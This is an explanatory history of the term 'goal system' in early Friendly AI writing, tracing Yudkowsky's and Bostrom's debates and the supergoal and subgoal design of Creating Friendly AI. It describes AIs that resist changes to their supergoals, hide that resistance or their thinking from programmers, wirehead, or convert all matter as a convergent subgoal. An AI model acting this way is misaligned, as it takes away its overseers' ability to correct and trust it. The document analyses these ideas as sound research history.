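# "Goal system": the early term for an AI's motivations, and what replaced it

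## What a goal system was, and how the idea began (1998–2000)

A goal system is the part of a mind that holds its goals, works out what would serve them, and chooses its actions accordingly. The term was most common between about 1998 and 2008, among a small circle of people who argued by email about machines more intelligent than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, used it most. The group used it to mean an architecture made up of a list of goals, the machinery that turned goals into plans, and whatever allowed the goals to change.

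The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, described a simple example of such a system in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, a post of 3 March 1999. His imaginary robot, RatioBot, moves around a two-dimensional world on a computer screen. It contains a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value. A module simulates every sequence of up to ten moves, compares the results with the list, and carries out the sequence that leads to the highest value within reach. A slightly smarter version, RatioBotII, has a planner that looks further ahead and gives the simulator intermediate targets. The list holds what Yudkowsky called supergoals, which the system values for themselves (Bostrom's term was "fundamental values"). The planner's targets are subgoals, which have value only because the system predicts that they lead to a supergoal.

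RatioBot has no way to rewrite its list of goals. Most of the early argument was about AIs that could rewrite theirs, because it concerned seed AIs. These were programs able to understand and improve their own code, and a program that can edit all of its code can also edit its goals.

Talk of goals was already common in AI and psychology, and other people used "goal system" without explaining it. One of them, Billy Brown, asked what would happen when an AI decided to "improve its own goal system". On 25 February 1999, Bostrom asked in reply by what standard the AI would improve it. Brown had in mind a program that rewrites its decision methods to make them faster and more flexible, until they no longer resemble anything human. "I don't count any of that as a change in fundamental values," Bostrom replied three days later. "Goal system" could refer either to the decision methods Brown was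 discussing or to the fundamental values Bostrom had in mind.

This exchange took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. In April 1999 Yudkowsky described its favourite topics as ranging from spectacular technology to anarcho-capitalist ethics. SL4, the list more closely associated with goal systems, came later. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000 and gives the name as "Shock Level Four". The name refers to Yudkowsky's scale of future technologies, which sorts people by how much they can face with "calm acceptance", according to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. Level four concerns superhuman intelligence. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), with the stated purpose of creating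 "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. The arguments of 1998 and 1999 and the main posts of September 2000 all appeared on the Extropians list, but by October 2000 Yudkowsky was reporting that he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had traded comments on Friendly AI on SL4.

### An AI with no initial goals

Yudkowsky announced his first full design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", on the Extropians list on 7 September 1998. The 210-kilobyte web document was about half finished. Its contents page listed chapters on seed AIs and "Interim Goal Systems", and a "Prime Directive" subtitled "No Asimov Laws", after the fixed rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The Prime Directive forbade programmers from ever letting "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. The novelist Damien Broderick objected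 that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied with a proposal to "let the AI make up its own bloody mind", except that he kept the ban on coercion and lies and told programmers to triple-check the goal reasoning and make sure the AI knew it was fallible.

That leaves a puzzle. An AI with no goals would seem to have no reason to do anything, including making up its mind. The Interim Goal System was Yudkowsky's solution, and he set out the reasoning for Bostrom in *Re: FAQ Additions*, a post of 24 February 1999:

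1. The AI starts with a blank slate and considers two propositions. P holds that at least one goal has a value other than zero. Not-P holds that every goal has a value of zero. The AI does not know the probability of P; call it p.
2. If not-P is true, all choices are equally good, so this possibility never favours one action over another.
3. If P is true, some choices may be better than others. The unknown p multiplies all of their values alike, so it drops out of any comparison.
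4. The AI can therefore act as if P were true, without assuming that it is. It now has one goal, G, whose content it does not know and whose value is unknown but not zero.

Yudkowsky gave this in a mixture of words and logical notation. As an equation, with E for the expected value of an action and V for its value if P is true, the comparison of actions a and b is

E(a) − E(b) = p × [V(a) − V(b)] + (1 − p) × 0.

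As long as p is above zero, it changes the size of the difference but not its sign. So far the argument is sound. For the same reason, someone choosing between two lottery tickets can ignore the chance that the organisers will cancel the draw.

The AI still doesn't know the bracketed term, V(a) − V(b), because knowing that something matters does not tell it what matters or which actions serve it. G might be joy, silence, or the number of pebbles on a beach. It might even be something to prevent, since Step 4 establishes only that its value is not zero, and that value could be negative. If the AI has no reason to think any candidate likelier than its opposite, the candidates cancel out, as not-P did, and it still has no reason to prefer a to b.

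Yudkowsky accepted that the AI needed some knowledge before it could choose, but thought that almost any knowledge would do. A capable AI would have rules of thumb that apply to goals in general, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it", so it could at least start by thinking about G. He called this case trivial. "Coding a Transhuman AI" gave a more ambitious version, which tied G to the difference in usefulness between present intelligence and superintelligence. Whatever G turns out to be, a smarter mind is better placed to discover it and bring it about, so the AI should become smarter. This argument is better because it does not depend on the content of G, but it needs the further premise that the smarter mind would pursue what it discovered to be valuable. Yudkowsky's 2008 retrospective, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, places the flaw near this premise. It says he had equated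 "right" with "universally compelling argument" and had never justified the step.

In September 2000, Hal Finney, another member of the list, raised a different objection. He wrote that "Choice presupposes a ranking system," in a message Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, and compared choosing one's own goals to proving one's own axioms. The objection applies to the 1999 argument from its first line onward. A program that weighs possibilities by value and picks the one with the highest value already prefers more value to less, and someone had to build it that way. Yudkowsky replied only that in that case there was no problem, presumably because an AI that could not choose its goals could not discard the ones it had.

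### The exchange with Bostrom

Bostrom proposed requiring superintelligences to have respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If an objective morality existed, they would discover it and change their values anyway. Yudkowsky accepted that outcome but disliked the method. He divided goals by how they got into the machine. Programmers impose what he called Arbitrary goals at startup and protect them with special-case code and monitoring. Interim goals follow from what the AI knows, and programmers protect them by explaining them in more detail. He feared that the two kinds would conflict. If an AI started with the goal "make humans happy" and also knew that its programmers had put that goal there, it would make its own estimate of the goal's value, probably with slightly different priorities. It would then have two versions of the same goal.

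The next day, 25 February, Yudkowsky went further, writing that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". He argued that goals as separate objects were an accident of human mental architecture, and that there were other ways to relate choices to a mind. He added that choices depend on knowledge, so they shift as intelligence grows, if only slightly. Bostrom disagreed on 27 February. He argued that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. It need not have emotions, since a cold, shrewd military commander may feel nothing and still aim to defeat the enemy.

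These two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about a program's parts and Bostrom's is about how to describe what the program does. A program may well contain no component that an engineer could label "goal", but it could still steer towards one outcome over others.

Their main disagreement was over whether reasoning can change a fundamental value. Bostrom held that people revise their lesser values by appeal to deeper ones, and that fundamental values have nothing deeper to appeal to. They may change, as they do at puberty, but not through rational choice, except in a special case he called the "mind-scan" situation. Yudkowsky countered that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from eating and surviving, to serving humanity, to bringing about the Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence), to "do what is right". Bostrom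 thought this last value close to empty, like "do what is the best thing to do". Yudkowsky replied that it made a difference, because he would abandon the Singularity if he came to think it wrong, so the Singularity could not be his fundamental goal.

RatioBot was Bostrom's attempt to make the distinction exact, but Yudkowsky rejected it as a model of people. He wrote that human purposes are propositions like any other, which have a degree of truth and no longer hold when their justification fails. He asked whether Bostrom thought his own fundamental values were true, and Bostrom answered on 4 March, "I don't understand that sentence."

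The rest of the disagreement depends on whether a goal is a kind of belief. If it is, evidence can overturn it, and a sufficiently intelligent AI will eventually overturn whatever goals its programmers wrote. But if a goal is the standard by which an agent judges proposed changes, evidence can correct the agent's plans without changing the goal. Yudkowsky concluded that any goals people programmed in would be wrong, and that the AI would replace them whatever anyone did. However, his evidence was about humans, and he had said in the same post that he was not describing how an AI must be. Bostrom agreed that humans do not work like RatioBot but called the question about AIs open, and the arguments available at the time did not settle it.

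### Joy by decree

Between those posts Yudkowsky tried to move the dispute from philosophy to engineering. *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes two imaginary AIs that have the same architecture but differ in whether their goals come with reasons. "Bostrom's AI" starts with the goal of maximising joy, an aim borrowed from the philosopher David Pearce, and the slots for the reasons behind that goal are empty. "Yudkowsky's AI" has an Interim Goal System, adjusted so that it too favours pleasure over pain, with the reasons written into its knowledge. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", which are fixed statements or special code in Bostrom's AI and rules of thumb with reasons attached in Yudkowsky's. At first the two make practically the same choices.

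Each AI then redesigns itself. Yudkowsky had just decided that a goal is a way of caching decisions, which saves the AI from working out in every situation which facts bear on which choices. He expected a seed AI to notice this and replace its goal system with something more fluid. The AI with interim goals can carry them over because it can rebuild each one from the reasons for it. The joy-maximiser has no reasons from which to rebuild its goal. It may keep its old, inferior goal system to preserve the one goal it cannot translate, or it may take the goal for a by-product of bad caching and drop it, after which nobody can predict what it will do. Half an hour later, Yudkowsky posted a summary saying that an integrated goal regenerates when damaged, while an arbitrary one falls apart.

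Nobody had built the machines in this thought experiment, and Bostrom's question to Brown applies fully to it. An AI that wanted to maximise joy would judge the redesign by its effects on joy, so it would have every reason to keep the goal intact. It would lose the goal only if it made a mistake about what the goal was. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he added that either AI, if its designer had made even a vague attempt at the job, would have "screamed for advice" before changing its goal system. The remaining point is that a goal stored in one place, with no record of why it is there, is easier to lose by accident. By 24 March 1999 Yudkowsky was defending little more than that. He called the old chapter on interim goals out of date, said he had separated the idea from objective morality, and rewrote the Prime Directive to tell programmers to spread goals through the AI's knowledge.

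### Default goals and the change of mind

The larger retreat came in 2000, and *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how it began. Yudkowsky still believed that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. By his own logic, that preference would carry no weight, because nothing would then be right or wrong. But it gave those people a reason to oppose his project now and support one that would respect their wishes. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, might be one of them. So Yudkowsky began to ask how a programmer would specify a fallback morality, and for the first time he had to work this out without relying on the AI to discover what was right.

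By September Yudkowsky was arguing on the Extropians list that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask, "for lack of anything better to do". Eugene Leitl (2000) quoted the message and replied that he did not believe in Santa Claus. In a post of 6 September, Yudkowsky argued that the AI will discard the programmers' initial suggestions if there is an objective morality. If there is none, he wrote, the AI has nothing better to replace them with and should keep them. Noticing that they lack an ultimate justification would be no reason to drop them, particularly since the programmers would have admitted this from the start. A day later he explained why an AI would have the supergoal of being friendly to humans: "Because the programming team put it there." Eighteen months earlier he had called that an Arbitrary goal and predicted that it would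 not last.

On 14 September he acknowledged that, unlike two years before, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there was no "meaning of life". He expected interim goals to appear as well, and thought that a programmer who knew this could fit them into a coherent whole. Part of his confidence came from his own history. His goals had once been wholly interim, and he had since added a fallback that had not collapsed, so perhaps an AI's would not either. One person's change of mind is weak evidence of how a self-modifying program would behave.

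Yudkowsky also became stricter about vocabulary, and on 6 September he complained that nobody else in the discussion was keeping supergoals and subgoals apart. He argued that once an AI is intelligent enough, programmers can tell it what to do but not how to do it. He also used the distinction to answer the common fear that an AI would kill humans who got in its way. An AI whose supergoal is to be friendly to humans would remove the interference and leave the humans alone, he said, because killing them would be a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal". In October he said the same error occurred in an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interruptions. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is right only if the machine has a goal that ranks above solving the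 conjecture. If solving it is the machine's only supergoal, wiping out humanity is a valid subgoal, and the danger Minsky described is real. The outcome therefore depended on whether the programmers had chosen the right supergoals, and in September Yudkowsky had already asked the list, under the title "Frontiers of Friendly AI", how programmers could change them afterwards.

In November he admitted he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the subject, because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. By then he was writing "Friendly AI", a supplement to "Coding a Transhuman AI". The first version, which he announced in April 2001, was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the parent document. Version 1.0 followed in June as *Creating Friendly AI*.

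## Supergoals, subgoals and desirability in Creating Friendly AI (2001)

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the fullest description of a goal system. It proposes that an AI should have only one supergoal, Friendliness, meaning roughly the behaviour that people would call benevolent. Everything else the AI pursued, including its own improvement, would have value only as a means to that end.

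The design existed only on paper. SIAI had not built a working system from it or run experiments on it. In his glossary, Yudkowsky describes the programming as still to come. He wanted a new language for it, but thought the institute would probably "hack something up out of Python" first. The design relied on a theory of intelligence from a companion text, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which, according to Fairweather in *Robot Ethics*, aimed to describe "in the abstract" how to create a general AI. The probabilities and payoffs in *Creating Friendly AI* are therefore illustrations, and Yudkowsky admitted pulling one set "out of a hat".

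### How desirability flows

A thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and the air conditioning at 74 steers a room towards 73, even if the number 73 appears nowhere in its program. Yudkowsky called this goal-oriented behaviour. A mind with goal-oriented cognition also has images of the state it wants and of the world as it is, and it picks the actions it predicts will lead from one to the other. Its choices therefore depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

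Desirability is the quantity that connects goals to actions. It starts at the supergoals and passes backwards along the AI's predictions. If B is desirable and the AI predicts that C will cause B, then C is desirable too, for as long as both conditions hold. In one example, an action has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has a desirability of 8.94. The AI takes the action, which is worth the difference, 14.81. If another event has an 83% chance of leading to the action, that event becomes a subgoal with a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the action's desirability later drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the subgoal's desirability falls to 8.35. Nobody has to adjust the subgoal by hand, because its desirability is derived from the action's.

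Yudkowsky's more literal name for desirability was "leads-to-supergoal-ness". Predictions usually chain together, and this clumsy name helps with the cases where they don't. Setting off a fire alarm empties a building, and an empty building is usually quiet, but setting off the alarm does not make the building quiet. An AI whose supergoal is quiet should treat the empty building as desirable, but not the alarm.

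A goal system is "cleanly causal" if one can describe it completely in terms of decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal in such a system is just a belief that one thing leads to another, so evidence can overturn it. This partly answers the question that divided Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 1999, whether a goal is a kind of belief. Supergoals are not beliefs in this part of the design, but a later part adds external reference semantics, which treats them as hypotheses that evidence can correct.

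### Friendliness as the only supergoal

In what Yudkowsky called a cleanly Friendly system, other goals get their desirability from Friendliness, so Friendliness does not overrule them. A robot under Asimov's laws, by contrast, can have all sorts of aims, and the laws block the ones that would hurt people. If the robot wanted power for its own sake, it would still seek power wherever the laws failed to apply. An AI of Yudkowsky's design would have no reason to gain power if it predicted that doing so would not serve Friendliness, so nothing would need to stop it.

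Yudkowsky's main example was self-improvement. Programmers may want a young AI to spend more effort on improving itself than on helping the people around it. Yudkowsky considered it an error to get this result quickly by making self-improvement a second supergoal, with a higher value than Friendliness. He told programmers to ask why they wanted the AI to improve, and the answer was that a more powerful Friendly AI could do more good later. The AI should reason the same way, that self-improvement leads to a more effective future AI, which leads to more Friendliness, provided that the future AI is still Friendly. Since most of the good lies in the future, the AI would still spend most of its time on self-improvement.

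Treating self-improvement as a supergoal instead of a subgoal makes a difference when it no longer serves Friendliness. Suppose the AI finds a redesign that would make it more intelligent but less Friendly. The redesign immediately loses its value if self-improvement is only a subgoal, but if it is a supergoal, the redesign keeps its value and the AI might choose it.

A young AI may not be able to work out such reasons itself, so programmers can supply them as "affirmations", which the AI treats as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to tell it so 90% of the time if this is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers make the statement in 9,000 where it is true and in 9 where it is false, so hearing it raises the AI's confidence from 10% to 99.9%.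 The size of this increase depends mostly on how rarely the programmers say false things. Yudkowsky therefore warned them not to exaggerate. If one in five of their "99% certain" statements turns out wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%".

### The formula, and why it was not enough

Yudkowsky wrote that the full system was easy to formalise, and he gave the formula in words. Let each supergoal i have a weight vᵢ, and let fᵢ(w) be the degree to which the world-state w fulfils it. The desirability of w is then

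D(w) = v₁f₁(w) + v₂f₂(w) + …

with one term for each supergoal. An action a can lead to many world-states, each with some probability P(w | a). The desirability of the action is the total over all of them,

D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × D(w),

and the AI takes the action with the highest total. (Yudkowsky described an integral, which is the same thing for a continuous range of outcomes.)

This is expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory, in which an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. D(w) is a utility function, which is the term later writers adopted. Subgoals do not appear in either line. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the formula goes directly from actions to world-states to supergoals.

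The formula also shows that a second supergoal can lead the AI to accept a loss of Friendliness. In a made-up example, Friendliness has a weight of 1 and self-improvement has a weight of 2. A redesign that raises self-improvement by 0.3 and lowers Friendliness by 0.4 changes the total by 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, so the AI carries it out. If Friendliness is the only supergoal, the same redesign scores −0.4 and the AI rejects it.

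With only one supergoal, the sum has one term, v × f(w). The weight v multiplies every option equally, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The choice then depends on f, the measure of how Friendly an outcome is, but the formula doesn't specify how to determine f.

Yudkowsky wanted subgoals, even though the formula works without them, because the formula requires predicting every possible result of every possible action, which no real computer can do. Even Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, could not follow every line of play to a win or a loss, so it evaluated positions partly by counting pieces, which have value in chess only as a means to winning. Subgoals serve the same purpose as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals", letting an AI work on one part of a plan without recalculating the rest.

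Cached values can go out of date, so *Creating Friendly AI* suggests that the AI use quick local rules to invent a plan, then check the finished plan once, all the way up to the supergoal, before acting. Some actions need a more thorough check than others, and the AI needs a quick way to tell which ones. For example, it should think harder before dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window than before opening a bottle of Coke.

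He did not think that anyone could build a mind by programming the formula. His "Law of Pragmatism" holds that any form of cognition that people can formalise mathematically is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". The law is a rule of thumb, and his glossary names Bayes' theorem as one of the few exceptions. In his design, the formula is a standard. A seed AI would regard its own complicated machinery as an approximation to the formula and correct the differences. This position is coherent, but it means that a proof about the formula would not be a proof about the machinery that determines what the AI does.

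### The AI that wanted thunder

In Yudkowsky's most detailed example, an AI has a camera, a microphone and control of a monitor, and for some reason it wants to make a loud noise. One stormy night, after the programmers have gone home, it records that flashes of light often come before swells of sound, and that brighter flashes are followed sooner by louder sounds. It already knows that changing the picture on its monitor changes the light reaching the camera. It hypothesizes that flashes cause noise, and considers flashing the monitor.

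The AI is 80% confident in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a flash produces a noise 95% of the time. A noise is worth 100 and flashing the monitor costs 1. There is also a 1% chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment whatever the AI does. It compares its options as follows:

- Flashing is worth 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76. If the hypothesis is wrong, real lightning may still bring thunder, which adds 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.19. After the cost of 1, the total is 75.19.
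- Not flashing is worth 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95.
- The net desirability of flashing is 75.19 − 0.95 = 74.24.

The AI flashes the monitor, and nothing happens. It uses Bayes' theorem to update its confidence in the hypothesis. Out of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 80, and in 4 of those the flash fails to produce a noise. The hypothesis is false in the other 20, which are all silent. In total, 24 worlds are silent, and the hypothesis is true in 4 of them, so the AI's confidence falls from 80% to about 17%. The AI then repeats the calculation.

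| Failed flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net desirability of another flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| 2 | 0.99% | −0.07 |

The AI tries once more and then gives up. Yudkowsky called this "Bayesian reinforcement". He argued that an AI does not need anything like pain or frustration to stop repeating a useless action. The action was a subgoal, which was a belief about causes, and the evidence went against that belief.

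He also thought that an AI that took its later attempts into account would make the same decisions, but said he couldn't be bothered to prove it. This is true if the AI wants only one noise, because each failure makes another attempt look worse, but not if it wants noises repeatedly. After two failures, a third flash still has about a 0.9% chance of confirming the hypothesis, and if it did, every later flash would be worth about 93. The chance of even one such flash is worth almost 0.9 now, far more than the 0.07 that the third attempt is expected to lose. An AI that looked ahead would therefore try again.

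Giving up after two attempts would also be a bad policy for curiosity, which fails most of the time. Yudkowsky proposed telling the AI this in advance. Suppose the programmers tell it that curiosity succeeds only once in a thousand tries but is very useful when it does, and the AI believes this with 98% confidence. Then 947 failures in a row lower its confidence only to 95%, and it takes 6,086 to lower it to 10%.

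### Desirability by association

Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI in which desirability spreads between things that merely occur together. Such an AI would notice that lightning accompanies thunder and acquire a "fondness" for flashes. It would then keep flashing its monitor without noticing that no noise followed, because its fondness for flashes would not depend on what they caused.

He went on to make three claims about what he called "causal, Friendliness-topped, cleanly contingent goal systems":

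1. A causal goal system naturally produces many useful behaviours, and avoids harmful ones, that would take special effort in an associational system.
2. Any feature that programmers can build into an associational system, they can build equally well into a cleanly Friendly one.
3. A cleanly Friendly system never needs significantly more computation than an associational or non-Friendly one.

Yudkowsky offered these claims as a challenge to readers and did not prove them. The thunder example supports the claim about useful behaviour, but the advantage comes from causal reasoning and not from Friendliness, since the AI in the example wants noise and benefits just as much. The claim about features is hard to test because he allowed programmers, as a last resort, to tell the AI that a behaviour leads "eventually to Friendliness" without explaining how. Almost any behaviour can become a subgoal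 that way. He put the computational slowdown at no more than 1% in a footnote, but he had no system to measure. He also conceded that keeping every subgoal up to date might prove intractable, in which case the AI would have to use approximations.

### Injunctions

Injunctions were one of Yudkowsky's precautions against approximations going wrong. An injunction is a planning rule that the AI follows even when its own view of the situation suggests an exception. For example, a person might always leave for the airport 30 minutes early. This wastes half an hour on most trips, but a late traveller can lose the price of a ticket and a day of travel, and travellers do not think of everything that could delay them, such as a twisted ankle. Over many trips the rule does more good than harm, so it is still a subgoal, valued for its results.

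People also use such rules against temptation. A dieter decides in advance not to eat cookies because a decision made next to a cookie is unreliable. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not need this help because it would not want the cookie, and the injunction would serve only as information about the calories. For the same reason, he saw no point in adding rules to protect other rules. Making a rule unconditional strengthens a human's resolve, but in an AI it only makes the rule less sensitive to circumstances. Injunctions make sense for an AI when the consequences of an action are too complicated to be worth computing, or when the AI is too young to predict them.

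An "ethical injunction" has no exceptions, because an AI that breaks it is more likely to be wrong than right. Yudkowsky's example is a rule against concealing anything from the programmers. If a young AI expects them to panic on learning what it is thinking, they are probably right to panic. A much more intelligent AI might have good reasons to hide something, so the rule should eventually lapse. But the AI itself has to decide when that happens, and a young AI that decides it is now intelligent enough to ignore the rule has probably gone wrong.

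Yudkowsky's answer was to write the exception into the injunction, letting the AI ignore it once the AI has greater-than-human intelligence and a healthy margin for error. He thought this was "probably safe", because an AI would not exaggerate its own intelligence to escape an inconvenient injunction. That reasoning holds only while the AI is still Friendly. He accepted that an AI that had stopped being Friendly would probably not care about injunctions, so they protect against honest mistakes but not against an AI with the wrong goals. He thought their main use was to let the programmers and a Friendly AI guard together against later versions that might go wrong.

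### Subgoal stomp

One of the failures people most often asked Yudkowsky about was the "subgoal stomp", in which an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the supergoal it was meant to serve. A harmless example is putting on your shoes before your socks. His main example was the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", a variant of Minsky's Goldbach conjecture example. The AI converts the solar system into a computer to work on the Riemann hypothesis, another problem about prime numbers, and kills everyone, probably including the person who asked for the proof.

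In a cleanly Friendly system this would be a mistake by the AI's own standards, because the plan does not lead to Friendliness. It could still happen if the AI did not look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky thought a crude test would help: an AI that checked how many grams of matter an action affected would see that this plan needed careful thought. He also argued that an AI able to convert the solar system would be smart enough to notice the problem, and that researchers would see many smaller errors in the laboratory first. For example, if a programmer asked the AI for the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks, and then asked at 7:13, the AI might answer "Six-thirteen PM" out of habit.

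This reassurance assumes that small errors come before large ones. Yudkowsky also described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which that assumption fails. A very young AI makes an innocent error that ruins its goal system, but nobody notices, and the problem emerges only when the AI is intelligent enough to hide it.

When Yudkowsky criticised Minsky's version in 2000, he had not allowed for a machine whose only supergoal is the proof. In Creating Friendly AI he did, and he blamed the programmers, who would have to show "sheer gibbering stupidity" to build one. They would be making the same error as programmers who make self-improvement a supergoal. They want the proof for the sake of other things, and not enough to kill six billion people, but they have given the AI the goal without those reasons. The danger extends beyond mathematics because extra computing power helps with many supergoals, so Yudkowsky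 called converting all available matter a "convergent" subgoal. An AI might do it for a tiny gain unless it had some goal that gave value to what was already there.

The term later acquired a different meaning. Alignment Forum's *subgoal stomp* defines it as the replacement of a supergoal by a subgoal, as when someone sets out to get rich for the sake of a better life and ends up caring only about money. In the 2001 sense, the AI can keep Friendliness as its supergoal while doing something that destroys it.

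A clean design therefore protects an AI against some mistakes about how to reach its goals, but not against a badly chosen supergoal. In February 2002 a correspondent signing as Zero Powers objected that the account of supergoals and subgoals did not solve the problem of keeping a superhuman AI friendly. "No, it's meant to clarify the question," Yudkowsky replied, and said the solution took a lot more theory. Without that theory, he feared, an AI's goals would stay fixed even where its programmers could see they were wrong, because the AI would judge every proposed correction by the goals it already had.

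## Correcting a mistaken supergoal, and the disputes on SL4 (2000–2006)

An AI that treats its supergoals as correct by definition has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Yudkowsky (2000) raised this problem in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, posted to the Extropians list on 28 September. The programmers of an early seed AI might have simplified its goals because it could not yet understand the full version, or they might since have changed their minds. He asked how they could get the AI to accept a change that would interfere with its existing goals. He also posed a harder case, in which the AI works out that it can protect its goals only by hiding its resistance. He ruled out ad hoc patches and asked for a basic feature of the AI's architecture or of the programmers' methods.

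*Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmer wants to remove the third. The AI's future self will pursue all three if it blocks the change, but only two if it allows it. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, so it blocks the change. Later writers called this tendency goal-content integrity. Subgoals do not cause the same problem, because the AI can see in advance that it would be right to drop one that turned out not to work.

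Dan Fabulich, who answered Yudkowsky within hours, suggested either shutting a primitive AI down and restarting it with new goals, or giving it the goal of doing what its programmers asked, even if they changed their minds. He had no solution to the harder case beyond inspecting the AI while it was still simple, and later watching it closely and asking it questions.

Restarting works only while the programmers can still shut the AI down and know that something is wrong. A goal of pleasing the programmers has a different weakness, which Yudkowsky illustrated in a series of comic dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to "love thy mommy and daddy", and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. If its supergoals are fixed, it ignores his protests. In the next version, the AI decides that its real supergoal is to make him satisfied with its goal system. It accepts his correction, then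 proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A third AI transforms the Midwest before it accepts that his later statements are probably better informed than his earlier ones. Only the last AI considers that it may have misunderstood him and asks before acting.

### Supergoals as hypotheses

The last AI has what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics. It treats Friendliness as something outside itself, and its own description of Friendliness as a hypothesis that may be wrong or incomplete.

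This is meant to avoid two opposite failures. An AI that aims at "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains" can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to achieve, which Yudkowsky called wireheading. An AI that aims at a fixed description won't do that, but it will also resist the programmers' improvements. An AI that aims at the thing the description approximates has no reason to do either. Editing its concept of Friendliness would not change Friendliness, just as editing its concept of the sky would not turn the sky green.

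What the programmers say about Friendliness then counts as evidence, just as their statement about curiosity did when it raised the AI's confidence from 10% to 99.9%. Yudkowsky used the same proportions for Friendliness. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that an action is Friendly, and the programmers say that it is unFriendly. They would say so 90% of the time if it were true, and once in 10,000 times if it were false. Writing U for "the action is unFriendly" and S for their statement, Bayes' theorem gives

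P(U | S) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999.

The programmers' silence is also evidence, though much weaker. They are more likely to comment on a bad action than on a good one, so hearing nothing raises the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly from 90% to about 95%.

An AI of this kind also has a reason to seek correction. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly on its own and a 90% chance if it asks the programmers first. If a correct choice has value V and asking reduces that value by c, a term he left out, then asking is better when 0.9V − c is greater than 0.5V, or when c is less than 0.4V. A ten-second delay easily meets this condition if the alternative is transforming the Midwest by mistake. But the advantage of asking shrinks as the AI becomes more confident in its own judgement, and an AI that overestimates its understanding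 of Friendliness will stop asking too soon.

Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to supergoals would not by itself produce this behaviour. If a goal's "probability" rises whenever someone presses a button, the AI may treat the button as its real goal. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. The AI needs some idea of what the programmers' statements are evidence about.

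### Learning the reasons behind the goals

Yudkowsky imagined a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles per hour. A falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they get to vehicle 4,145. An AI that treats each instruction as an unrelated fact has no basis for choosing that vehicle's speed, but one that has considered why the programmers kept giving the same instruction can make a reasonable guess.

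Shaper/anchor semantics gives the AI access to those reasons. A shaper is anything that influences a person's moral conclusions, such as a belief in equality, or the deeper expectation that exceptional treatment needs an exceptional reason. If someone proposes that an AI should give less weight to people whose surnames begin with P, because they are responsible for 90% of all mime performances, the AI can check that claim and reject the conclusion if the claim is false. Similarly, if a factual error led its programmers to a wrong moral conclusion, the AI can correct the error and keep the principle behind their statement. An anchor marks a judgement that the programmers cannot fully explain. If their stated argument for it collapses, the AI looks for a good reason that they failed to mention before it drops the judgement. External reference lets programmers correct the AI's supergoals. With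 shapers and anchors, the AI can also correct mistakes that the programmers haven't noticed.

Causal validity semantics extends this to the design of the AI itself. An AI that is typing "friendly" and finds "frq" on the screen will delete the q, because the q did not come from its plan. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see its own code in the same way, as the result of its programmers' plan, which a typing error, a bug or a bad theory might have disrupted. It could then repair parts of its architecture that did not carry out the programmers' intentions. The programmers could even tell it that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, and ideally it would rewrite itself without those semantics. The rule behind this is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". Yudkowsky admitted that the rule has no starting point, since human purposes came from evolution, which had no purpose,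 and that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers: adaptations that nearly everyone shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs. Friendliness would ultimately rest on the first two, so the programmers' own opinions would not be the final standard. He expected selfish desires mostly to cancel out when the AI combined the desires of all humanity, because each person's selfish desires centre on a different person, while altruistic desires would reinforce each other. He offered no data for this, and a shared preference for one's own family or group might not cancel out.

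### When the AI stops trusting its programmers

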